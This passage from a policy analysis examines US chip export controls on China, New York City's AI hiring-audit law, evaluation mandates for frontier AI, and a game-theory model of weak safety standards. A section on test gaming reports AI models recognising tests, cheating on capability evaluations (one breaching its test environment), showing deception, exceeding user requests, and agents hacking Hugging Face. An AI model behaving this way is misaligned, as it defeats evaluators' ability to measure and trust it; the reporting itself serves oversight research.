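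The controls cut affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group, and from the whole world by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the lost supply. But these firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among their Chinese suppliers, patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, though from a very low base. They went from about two a year for every hundred suppliers to about nine.

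Officials weighed each product's military use and whether other countries sold it when deciding which to drop, so the selection was not random. When the two groups of firms were matched more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. The affected firms also became slightly smaller, with sales down 3.4% and capital down 5.7%.

A World Bank study, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite for patents. It compared Chinese firms that the US government added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. American companies need a licence to sell to listed firms, and officials usually refuse. After listing, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when weighting patents by citations. The whole decline came from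 firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) traced the effects using patents and company accounts from 2000 to 2021. It counted how often Chinese and American patents cite each other and treated fewer citations as a sign of decoupling. In more decoupled fields, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower profits, productivity and market value. Listed firms lost profits and produced less innovation, as did firms that build on their technology. Firms whose inventions the listed firms use became more productive and did more original research. According to *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling and Dependence*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, an earlier version of the study found that fields that decoupled more tended to depend more on American technology a few years later.

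The fourth study, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), tracks the finances of 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but measures of solvency hardly changed. The sample includes only firms that kept publishing accounts for at least three years after listing, so it leaves out any that collapsed in that time and could understate the losses. The study may also overstate the fall in revenue, because the data do not show whether a listed company moved business to a new affiliate with a different name.

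| Study | What the control hit | Patents | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | particular goods | up 41.3% | sales down 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | particular firms | down 9.9% | not studied |
| Han and colleagues | particular firms and the fields around them | down at listed firms, more original work upstream | profits down at listed firms |
| Albertson and colleagues | particular firms | not studied | revenue down 58% |

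The studies disagree about patents, but all three that looked at finances found that the targets became poorer.

The difference in patents arises because a firm that loses one imported component still has its other suppliers, its customers and its foreign research partners, and has a strong reason to design a replacement. A firm on the Entity List loses almost all its American ties at once, including the co-inventors whose absence explains the whole decline in the World Bank study. Like the 2007 rule, the chip controls since 2022 restrict goods, but an advanced AI chip is far harder to replace than most of the machinery and electronics on the 2007 list.

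Each study compares firms that a control hit with firms that it did not, so it misses any effect common to both groups. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted firms in the same technology field also filed somewhat fewer patents. If some of the comparison firms were also harmed, the 9.9% figure underestimates the damage. The upstream gains that Han and colleagues found, however, would reduce the overall damage. Nobody has added up all these effects for the country as a whole.

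Patents are also a doubtful measure of what Washington cares about. A firm that spends three years reinventing a part it used to import may file a dozen patents and end up with a worse part. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, American policy is aimed more at AI and the computing it needs than at the chip industry itself. None of the four studies measures computing power or isolates the effect of the October 2022 chip rules. Their results show that Chinese firms invent more in response to controls under some conditions, but not whether Chinese developers have ended up with more computing than they would have had without the controls.

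### The cost to American companies

Controls also cost the country that imposes them. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 250 events between 2010 and 2022 in which Washington restricted the Chinese customers of American companies. The supplier's share price fell by an average of 2.5% more than overall market movements would predict, a loss of about $857 million in market value for each affected supplier and $130 billion in all.

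Suppliers went further than the law required. They became 50% to 75% more likely to end relations with Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and formed over 60% fewer new relations in China. Over the next three years they found no extra customers at home or in friendly countries to replace the lost business, and their revenue, profits and employment fell. The targeted Chinese firms found new Chinese suppliers, and sales rose at the non-American companies that already supplied them. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on chips, sold more to China for several years until the Dutch government gave in to American pressure.

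This is good evidence that acting on the fourth premise has a cost, but weaker evidence that the premise is false. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, not money the country spent. Investment in plant and equipment, which would fall first if these companies were giving up their future lead, did not fall significantly. The average supplier in the sample is also a poor guide to Nvidia. Demand for Nvidia's best chips has exceeded supply for much of the period since 2022, so it could usually sell elsewhere what it could not sell in China.

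ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the exclusion of American firms from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". This argument would be stronger if the worldwide shortage of AI chips ended, because American firms would then need the Chinese sales. Until then, the comparison between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's favours supporters of the controls. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports tight controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. That ratio compares single chips and is unrelated to the 17 in Rhodium's forecast of total computing.

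### A policy that changed direction

The fifth premise has held up worst. The Biden administration tightened the chip limits in October 2023 and added worldwide caps in January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped that May. In April 2025 officials stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, then let sales resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Less than a year later, the Commerce Department cut off rented computing and added licence requirements for five countries that had not faced them before.

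Defenders reply that controls have to change because the technology does. An analyst at CNAS (2023) welcomed the October 2023 update and expected the rules to remain "a moving target". This argument holds when officials lower a performance limit because chip designers have got round it. Companies can see such updates coming, and they learn that redesigning chips is pointless. But when policy reverses, companies learn to prepare for the next reversal. A Chinese buyer who has watched the H20 banned and unbanned within a few months will stock up while sales are allowed and spend on domestic chips in case the ban returns.

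Alternating between tighter and looser controls may be worse for the United States than following either policy consistently. Each tightening gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply, and each loosening gives them chips to use until that supply is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology made part of this point about H200 exports, which it said give Chinese developers high-end chips they would not otherwise have and create ambiguity for enforcement. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled middle path is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of the president's technology advisers will stop Washington from committing to either course.

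### Four forecasts for 2030

Rhodium also estimated the outcomes of the two consistent policies, using the ratio of computing installed in the United States to all computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American computing through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the government stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on whether Chinese factories manage to expand their output of AI chips.

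The table gives the ratio for 2030. The numbers in brackets are the inverse, showing how many units of computing Chinese firms have for every 100 in the United States.

| Policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times (20) | 3 times (33) |
| Strict | 17 times (6) | 5 times (20) |

The headline figure for strict enforcement, 17 times, assumes a weak Chinese response. With a strong response, the same policy gives 5 times, so anyone who quotes only the first figure is also predicting that Chinese factories will respond weakly.

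Strict enforcement lowers the bracketed figure by about 14 units if Chinese output grows slowly and 13 if it grows fast. Fast growth raises the figure by about 14 units under the strict policy and 13 under the transactional one. The choice of policy and the success of Chinese factories therefore matter almost equally, and the effect of each barely depends on the other.

This allows a rough test of the claim that strict controls backfire. Under the assumptions least favourable to strict controls, strict enforcement is certain to make Chinese output grow fast, and a transactional policy is certain to keep it slow. Chinese firms would then have 20 units in 2030 under either policy. For strict controls to leave them with more computing than a deal would, the controls would have to cause more than the entire difference between Rhodium's two output forecasts. This is hard to believe because Beijing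 was subsidising the industry before the controls and is discouraging Nvidia purchases now, so some of Beijing's push for domestic chips would come regardless.

Rhodium rounded its ratios, so the tie at 20 could hide a small difference, and the optimistic output forecast is a judgement that could be too low. The estimates stop in 2030, and the two lines could still cross later if the controls give China an industry that keeps growing faster. American officials would also have lost a means of pressure, because further controls would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips.

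### Faster substitution and a better-off target

Export controls can speed up China's switch to domestic chips and still reduce its total computing. People who say the controls backfired often cite evidence of the faster switch, which doesn't show that total computing rose. Suppose Chinese firms would have had 100 units of computing without the controls, 90 from foreign chips and 10 from domestic ones, but with the controls they have 20 foreign units and 40 domestic ones. Domestic output is four times what it would have been, but total computing is 60 units instead of 100. With 20 foreign units, the controls would have backfired only if domestic output had passed 80 units, eight times what it would have been without them.

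The case that the controls have worked depends on this distinction. In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, an article for AI Frontiers, Miller (2025) proposed judging the controls by China's ability to make chips, the quality of its AI models and its share of the AI infrastructure market.

Since then, the evidence on chipmaking has mostly supported the controls. Huawei surprised Washington in September 2023 with a phone whose processor a Chinese factory had made at 7 nanometres, well past the 14 to 16 nanometre limit that the controls were supposed to enforce. But a country can pass that limit and still fall further behind the leader. Feith notes that one of Huawei's newest AI chips, three months after its launch, still trailed Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

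Chinese developers were renting Nvidia computing in South-East Asia until November 2026, which also suggests that Chinese chips would not have served them equally well. Moonshot's warning about release times makes sense only if the foreign chips were very valuable to it.

The case for export controls is weakest on models. The best Chinese models in late 2026 are only some months behind the American ones, and China makes the strongest open-weight models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and on this evidence that is right. But controls could achieve something without stopping China, for example by keeping its models eight months behind instead of two. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Distillation makes this harder to judge, because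 it lets Chinese models stay close to American ones even as China falls further behind in computing power.

The evidence up to 2026 is consistent with export controls having raised costs and cut the computing available to Chinese developers, while speeding up their move to their own chips. It doesn't show that this move has left the developers better off. Whether the controls were worthwhile depends partly on when computing matters most. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe this could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, and that the United States can risk slowing its own labs for safety only if Chinese labs slow down too. Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others see it as an ordinary step in AI development, and expect controls mainly to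 drive China towards self-reliance.

The first group focuses on 2027, when strict enforcement would double the American advantage from 6 to 12 times before Chinese factories have had time to respond. The second group thinks even 2030 is too early to judge the controls.

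## Evaluation mandates

Evaluation mandates apply directly to the companies whose conduct lawmakers want to change, whereas chip controls act on developers beyond the reach of American law. Companies' responses to a mandate should therefore be easier to predict. But a mandate requires only testing, and lawmakers want safer products. Testing will lead to safer products only if companies accept that the duty applies to them and look hard for bad results, even though finding one will cost them money. The tests must also measure how products behave in use, and continue to do so once companies are aiming to pass them. Finally, bad results must change what companies release.

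Each step depends on the one before, so modest weaknesses compound. If each of the four steps works in 80% of the cases that reach it, the mandate changes the release in about 41% (0.8⁴) of the cases that matter.

The frontier AI laws are too new to test the whole sequence of responses they assume. The longest record of how companies react to an evaluation mandate comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

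### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", software that helps choose whom to hire or promote. Each year they must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool. These duties fall on employers, although most lease the software from a vendor.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

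For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same program, depending on how each describes its hiring. It provides no formal way to challenge an employer's own judgement about whether it is covered.

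A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, has judged its tool exempt, has never heard of the law, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that complied but not the ones that failed to. Law360 reported that the study found most of the city's employers had opted out, but the study can't show that. The sample also consisted mainly of companies that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of cleaners or warehouse staff.

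The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That employer did respond to the law, but nobody can tell whether its choice helped applicants, because no law requires employers to measure the bias of human recruiters.

Few audits appeared later either. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 audits in the law's first six months. A crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies in September 2024, according to *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024).

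In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department in charge waited for complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Its staff had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

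All 32 employers had posted an audit, so the comparison shows how loosely the city checked employers that had accepted the duty, but it reveals little about those that had not. Better handling of calls is unlikely to reach employers that had not accepted it, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

Frontier AI laws give developers much less room to dispute whether they are covered, because a company can't easily deny that it used more than 10^26 operations or earned more than $500 million. New York City's definition is closer to what lawmakers care about, which is how much the software influences an employment decision, but it leaves each employer to judge that influence. Drafters may have to accept either that weakness or those of training compute, which is a cruder measure and goes out of date.

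### Why a firm might prefer not to know

Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias and requires no action when an audit finds it. Posting a bad result can still be expensive because it gives evidence to federal regulators and to lawyers for rejected applicants. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

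Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an audit costs $50,000 and has an even chance of finding bias. Posting a bad result costs the employer an average of $1 million in lawsuits and lost reputation. An employer that posts nothing has a 5% chance of paying the maximum fine. If there is bias, there is also a 10% chance that somebody exposes it, which would cost the employer $2 million.

| What the employer does | Cost if the tool is fair | Cost if the tool is biased | Average cost |
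|---|---|---|---|
| Never audits | $27,000 | $227,000 | $127,000 |
| Audits and posts only a good result | $50,000 | $277,000 | $164,000 |
| Audits and posts any result | $50,000 | $1,050,000 | $550,000 |

Not auditing is the employer's cheapest choice. If the city improves enforcement until the chance of a fine passes about 18%, the employer starts to audit but posts only good results. Even if the city catches every violator, posting bad results doesn't become the cheapest choice unless the yearly fine rises above $800,000.

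At the original 5% chance of a fine, an employer does better to audit the tool and fix it than to stay ignorant if the repair costs less than about $155,000. A mandate of this kind therefore works best on problems that firms could have fixed cheaply.

The audits that employers published look like the middle row of the table, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool.

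This evidence is not proof. The interviewees were talking about whole tools, while the 386 figures are individual ratios, and a tool with 30 ratios breaks the rule if even one is low. The published audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios because each was for a group that made up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for small groups vary the most by chance, so some of the omitted ones were probably low.

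The fines are small for frontier developers, but these companies have strong reasons of their own to look for flaws, since a model that escapes its test environment can hurt its developer first. They would rarely gain by running no tests, and are more likely to be tempted to test gently, by choosing tests that the model should pass or stopping before the testers have tried everything. California's law leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so gentle testing can comply with it.

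What developers publish is a poor guide to how thoroughly they look for risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May, explains how the company's practices match California's law and the EU code of practice. The company's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it handles severe risks. That framework includes practices that go beyond the law, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

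The two documents can be read as a legal minimum and a more demanding voluntary policy. If only the newer one counts as the framework California requires, OpenAI could relax the older one's stricter practices without publishing the justification that the state demands for changes. Readers also could not learn from either document about a test that the company decided not to run.

### When the test becomes the target

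A firm that tests its product carefully may still learn little about how it behaves in use. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that lawmakers developed audit duties for predictive systems, which do one job, such as scoring applicants. Developers test these systems on held-out data with known outcomes and count the errors, and another evaluator can repeat the test.

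A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators turn to benchmarks, standard sets of questions on subjects such as reasoning or coding. Wang and colleagues call the connection between these benchmarks and real tasks "often quite tenuous". A different prompt or further fine-tuning can also change how the model behaves. They conclude that evaluators who test a model on its own, before anyone has put it to use, may misjudge where harm will arise.

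The objection is strong for harms like bias or bad legal advice, which depend on who uses the model and for what, but weaker for dangerous abilities. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during a test has the skill to do so, but if it fails, someone with better tools or more patience might still succeed with the same model. A test that finds a dangerous ability is therefore more trustworthy than one that finds none, and a developer that takes this seriously will treat an uncertain result as if the ability had been found. OpenAI did so in August 2026 with its Astra model, announcing that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

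Scores also lose meaning when companies compete on them, as Goodhart's law predicts. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can choose to publish only its best score benefits from luck. Suppose 27 equally good variants are tested honestly, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

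Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much a product's behaviour in a test can differ from its behaviour in use. The official American emissions test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds that every carmaker knew. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and switched the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had revealed the difference by driving some of the cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board.

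Recent AI models sometimes recognise that they may be in a test, although no engineer programmed them to, as Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

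AISI has also caught models trying to cheat in its capability tests, and it treats its count as a minimum because its detection may miss some attempts. In one hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to pass, a model's attempt to cheat went outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and a model also looks safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects a test. An evaluator who finds a surprising score has to work out which of these, if either, caused it.

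Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In a review of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its alignment audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, in which a model has to give up or break the rules. These tests should catch a repeat but are less likely to catch a fault that nobody has seen yet, and the company says that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

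### When a bad result stops a release

Tests can still lead a developer to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had seen high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

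No law required OpenAI to hold the model back. The loss to OpenAI was also limited. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the decision as a delay, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

Test results had already changed how OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. After the August finding about the model's hacking abilities, OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. When the model came out in early September, the company kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

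OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks after an accident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted one of those runs on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that can block even internal use of a model, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

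These decisions show that a bad result can change what a company does without any legal duty. They are weak evidence for what a legal duty would add, because a mandate makes a difference only at a company that would otherwise have ignored the result or never run the test. OpenAI ran the test and acted on the result.

Companies also react differently. In August, days before OpenAI paused some of its model work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two may have had different test results, so the contrast doesn't prove that one was more careful. But Anthropic's admission about its own audits is a reason to trust such assurances less, from any company.

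Both companies were preparing to go public, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so caution may have been good for business that month. A legal duty would be most useful when caution no longer brings good publicity.

Outsiders cannot tell how often bad results change a release. They learn about a shelved model if a newspaper or the company reports it, but not about a model that was released despite doing badly in an internal test. The New York researchers had the same problem with audits, since they could see only the ones that employers chose to post.

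A law that sets a limit and prohibits the release of any model that fails it gives firms more reason not to find a bad result, because that result would cost them more. In the hiring example, a rule that forced employers to scrap a biased tool would raise the $1 million cost of posting a bad result and leave the cost of never auditing unchanged. A law with a strict limit therefore also needs to tightly control who does the testing.

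### Taking the test out of the firm's hands

Outside testers are the most common proposal, but they help much less if the firm they examine chooses and pays them. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Duflo and colleagues (2013) of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. Many of those auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it.

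The researchers had auditors randomly assigned to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Illinois has adopted part of this design for frontier AI by prohibiting auditors' pay from depending on their findings, but that alone doesn't stop a developer from picking a lenient auditor.

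Testers also need access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. Neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data. An auditor of a frontier model in the same position could do little more than check that the developer's paperwork was consistent.

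Another repair would stop firms from hiding bad results. New York City, which has no central collection of audits, could require auditors to record each audit in a register before they begin. In the hiring example, suppose the chance of a fine has risen to 50%. Without a register, the employer audits and posts only good results, at an average cost of $287,000. With one, it must either post every result for $550,000 or never audit for $374,000, so it stops auditing and knows less about its own software.

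Lawmakers could avoid this by raising the fine or by making it less damaging for firms to disclose bad results. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered employers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for what a required audit reveals. The research on medical devices suggests that broad protection would remove a reason to be careful. A narrower safe harbour could cover only the faults that a firm reports and repairs by a deadline.

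A regulator could test a released model without warning by buying access through ordinary accounts and comparing the model's behaviour with what the developer reported. This would expose a company that had submitted a specially prepared version for evaluation, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The method works less well when the model may recognise a test from artificial-looking questions, which can happen even if the developer does not know the test date.

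Real use is harder for an AI system to mistake for a test, and developers already have other AI systems read records of what their agents do and the reasoning they write down. But AISI's tests suggest that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, so regulators can't count on it to replace tests.

Duties triggered by incidents do not need a test that predicts what will happen in use. They come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but smaller accidents can warn of larger ones. Their weakness is that they again depend on the firm's own judgement and effort. The hack of Hugging Face did not meet California's reporting threshold, and a company that monitors its models loosely will detect fewer incidents to report.

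Regulators could counter this by penalising late discovery as well as late reporting, and by requiring every developer to run a new test after each serious incident. Anthropic added such tests for its own models, but its competitors' models may have the same fault.

Wang and colleagues would rely less on testing models and more on other barriers between a model and harm. For a biological weapon, these could include controls on laboratory materials, which would work even if a developer's tests missed the danger.

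## A model in which a weak safety standard lowers safety

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. One trains a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular job, such as summarising doctors' notes or screening job applicants. A law can place safety duties on either company or on both. New York City's audit law placed them on the employers that used the software, not on the software vendors, who could adjust their own efforts in response.

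Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to work out what the first company would do. They proved that a weak standard on the second company alone can make the finished product less safe than no standard at all. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the paper in July 2026.

### Two firms and a safety floor

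A general developer moves first and brings a model to performance p0 and safety s0. A specialist then adapts it, raising these to p1 and s1, and sells the product. Buyers pay a for each unit of performance and b for each unit of safety. The general developer receives a share δ of this revenue and the specialist keeps the rest. Each firm pays for its own improvements, and an improvement twice as large costs four times as much:

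general developer's profit = δ(a·p1 + b·s1) − c0(p0² + s0²)

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)(a·p1 + b·s1) − c1((p1 − p0)² + (s1 − s0)²)

The paper also allows safety work to make performance work cheaper or dearer. The example below leaves that out.

Before either firm invests, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one firm or both. A firm that would lose money by complying can quit, and then neither firm earns anything. The general developer can foresee how the specialist will respond, so solving the game means starting with the specialist's choice and working backwards.

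Let a, b, c0 and c1 all equal 1, and let the firms split revenue equally, so δ = 0.5.

### No rule

Each additional unit of safety earns the specialist 0.5 in revenue. The specialist's marginal cost is 2 × (s1 − s0), so it adds 0.25 whatever level it started from. In general, it adds (1 − δ)b ÷ (2c1).

The general developer knows this, so it expects each unit of safety it builds in to raise the final level by a full unit and earn it 0.5. Its cost of adding a little more is 2 × s0 per unit, so it also stops at 0.25, or δb ÷ 2c0 in general. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Performance is also 0.5 by the same reasoning, so revenue is 1, and each firm earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

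Without a rule, the general developer would be worse off if it skipped safety work altogether. It would save 0.0625, but the specialist would still add only 0.25, so final safety would fall by 0.25 and the general developer would lose 0.125 in revenue.

### A weak floor on the specialist

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.45. This looks harmless, because the product already reaches 0.5.

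The specialist chooses the larger of s0 + 0.25 and 0.45. If the general developer sets s0 anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the specialist has to bring the product up to exactly 0.45. Spending within that range earns the general developer no extra revenue, so if it goes below 0.2, it may as well go to zero.

It then saves the same 0.0625 as before, but final safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, so it loses 0.025 in revenue. Its profit rises from 0.375 to 0.4125 if it stops investing in safety, so it stops. The specialist now has to do all the safety work, at a cost of 0.2025, and its profit drops to 0.21. It still complies because quitting would leave it worse off, but it does only the minimum because more safety work would cost more than it earned.

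In this model, a weak standard lowers safety because its legal guarantee removes a threat to the general developer. Without the law, the specialist would let safety slide if the general developer did less. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer calling such a rule a tool for the general developer to "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist".

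The general developer gains by contributing nothing to safety if half of the resulting fall in safety is less than 0.0625, which is true for any floor above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Floors between 0.375 and 0.5 lower safety, by as much as a quarter near 0.375. Floors above 0.5 can't lower safety, because they require the finished product to be safer than it would have been without them. For example, a floor of 0.6 on the specialist raises safety to 0.6, even though the general developer still contributes nothing.

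A small duty on the general developer doesn't solve the problem. If it must reach 0.1 while the specialist must reach 0.45, meeting the minimum costs it 0.01 and leaves it 0.4025. That is still more than the 0.375 it earns at its original 0.25, so it does only the minimum. If it must reach 0.2, meeting the minimum costs 0.04 and leaves 0.3725, so it goes back to 0.25.

### Adequate floors on both

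Suppose instead that the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist a level of 1. Each firm now adds 0.5 of safety at a cost of 0.25. Total revenue rises to 1.5, and each firm still spends 0.0625 on performance, so each earns 0.75 − 0.0625 − 0.25 = 0.4375.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.45 on the specialist | Floors of 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by general developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
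| Safety added by specialist | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Final performance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General developer's profit | 0.375 | 0.4125 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.375 | 0.21 | 0.4375 |

Safety doubles and both firms are better off. They could have chosen these levels without a rule, but neither could trust the other to do so. Each firm bears the full cost of its own safety work and collects half of the return, so without a rule both do too little. If the general developer had put in 0.5, relying on a promise from the specialist, the specialist would have done best to add only its usual 0.25. The specialist would then have earned 0.5, and the general developer only 0.3125. The general developer foresees this and doesn't put in 0.5. The floors act as a commitment device, because the general developer can invest knowing that the specialist must meet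 its own floor.

In the same example, the firms' profits depend on which of them the floor covers. A floor of 0.5 on the general developer alone raises safety to 0.75 and gives the firms the same profits as the broken promise. Specialists would therefore like a law that covers only the general developer. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone also brings safety to 1, but the general developer then builds in only about 0.16, just enough to keep the specialist from quitting, and takes all the profit.

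Laufer and colleagues suggest that the value of such a commitment may help explain why some firms openly call for regulation. Firms might also have other reasons, such as wanting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to comply with.

In the model, the firms can agree only on how to split revenue, so they need a regulator to commit them to safety levels. But if an official can measure each firm's safety level well enough to enforce a floor, the firms could perhaps write the same levels into their contract. The case for using regulation as a commitment is strongest where outsiders with legal powers can check things that a business partner can't, such as how a developer trained and tested its model.

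### When buyers care less about safety

The range of floors that backfire depends on what buyers pay for safety. When the general developer can drop its safety work to zero, the width of the range is

δb ÷ 4c0

With the numbers above, the range is 0.125 wide, from 0.375 to 0.5. If buyers pay half as much for safety while the price of performance stays the same, the product reaches a safety level of only 0.25 without a rule, and the range shrinks to between 0.1875 and 0.25. If they pay nothing for safety, the range disappears because there is no voluntary safety work to withdraw, and almost any floor raises safety.

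The paper's general proof has a similar limit. It covers cases where safety and performance work are independent or help each other, and some where they interfere with each other. With all the basic costs equal to 1, the interference term must be smaller than b ÷ a, the price of safety relative to performance. If buyers pay a fifth as much for safety as for performance, the proof covers only interference below 0.2. Beyond that, the market would produce no safety work on its own, so a weak standard could not reduce it.

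The range of floors that backfire also narrows when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. If the general developer receives 20% instead of 50%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire, because the general developer was contributing less to begin with.

The danger that a weak standard will lower safety is greatest in markets that already reward safety fairly well. If hospitals pay more for reliable software, for example, both firms have a reason to invest in reliability, and a lax rule can weaken it. The danger is much smaller for harms to people who aren't customers, because customers have little reason to pay extra for a chatbot that won't help a stranger build a weapon. Developers have other reasons to prevent such harms, such as lawsuits and reputation, but the model includes these only insofar as they affect revenue.

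### Testing the other premises

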